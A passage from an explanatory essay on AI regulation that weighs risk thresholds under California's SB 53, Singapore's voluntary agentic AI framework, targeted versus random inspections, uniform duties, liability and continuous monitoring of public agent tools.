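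California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on numerical thresholds. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Two accountants will almost always agree on a company's revenue, so disputes between raters largely disappear.

Agreement about which developers meet SB 53's threshold is little evidence that the threshold tracks risk. A large developer has the same duties whether or not its newest model is harmless. A ten-person company whose agent moves money for hospitals has no duties under the law if it built the agent on someone else's model. The threshold suits SB 53 better than it would suit rating agents' tools, because the law addresses dangers that come from the most capable models.

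Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to consider factors such as an agent's access to sensitive data and whether its actions are reversible, then to limit its tools and autonomy and decide when a person must approve a step. Tool ratings cover much the same factors, and two companies could assess them differently. They would then adopt different controls without either breaking a law. The framework's weakness is that a careless company can ignore it.

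### Why regulators still use tiers

Even poor ratings can help a regulator choose which systems to inspect. Suppose it can inspect only 115 of the 1,000 systems in the earlier example. If it inspects the 115 that raters flagged, it will reach 70 of the 100 high-risk systems, about six times as many as the 12 or so it would reach by picking at random.

A regulator that inspects only flagged systems will never find the 30 that were missed. Spending part of its time on random checks of cleared systems would help. In a sample of 100, it could expect to find three or four that should have been flagged, enough to estimate how many others there are and perhaps to see what they have in common.

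Putting the same duties on everyone would remove the need for ratings, but extending the high-risk duties to the 885 cleared systems, at €216,000 each, would cost about €191 million. That would reach 30 more dangerous ones, at €6.4 million each. By contrast, if keeping a log of an agent's calls cost €1,000 a year, covering the same 885 systems would cost less than €1 million a year. A law could also raise duties in several small steps, so that the difference between ratings of 69 and 71 matters less. This would create more boundaries to argue about, but less money would depend on each one.

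Liability postpones the rating until something has gone wrong. A court then judges a single event with the records in front of it, and studies of finished agent runs suggest that people agree more under those conditions. The prospect of paying damages also gives developers a reason to be careful with systems that no rater flagged. But compensation comes only after the harm, a bankrupt developer may be unable to pay it, and a victim may struggle to prove which of several companies' agents caused the loss. Liability is better suited to a mistaken payment than to a leak of medical records, which money can't undo.

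Continuous monitoring would let regulators correct a system's risk class as they learn how people use it. As part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein tracked public tools that let agents make financial transactions. Public tools can give early warning of capabilities that AI companies later add to their own assistants. For example, an unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to its assistant and eight months before OpenAI did. However, download counts don't show whether agents call a tool, and tracking public tools misses the ones companies keep private.

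Monitoring still requires ratings, because someone has to decide which of the many public tools to examine closely. A wrong choice there is easier to correct than a wrong legal class. The regulator can add a tool to its watch list the same day, whereas the European Commission reviews the AI Act's list of high-risk uses once a year and has to pass a legal act to change it.
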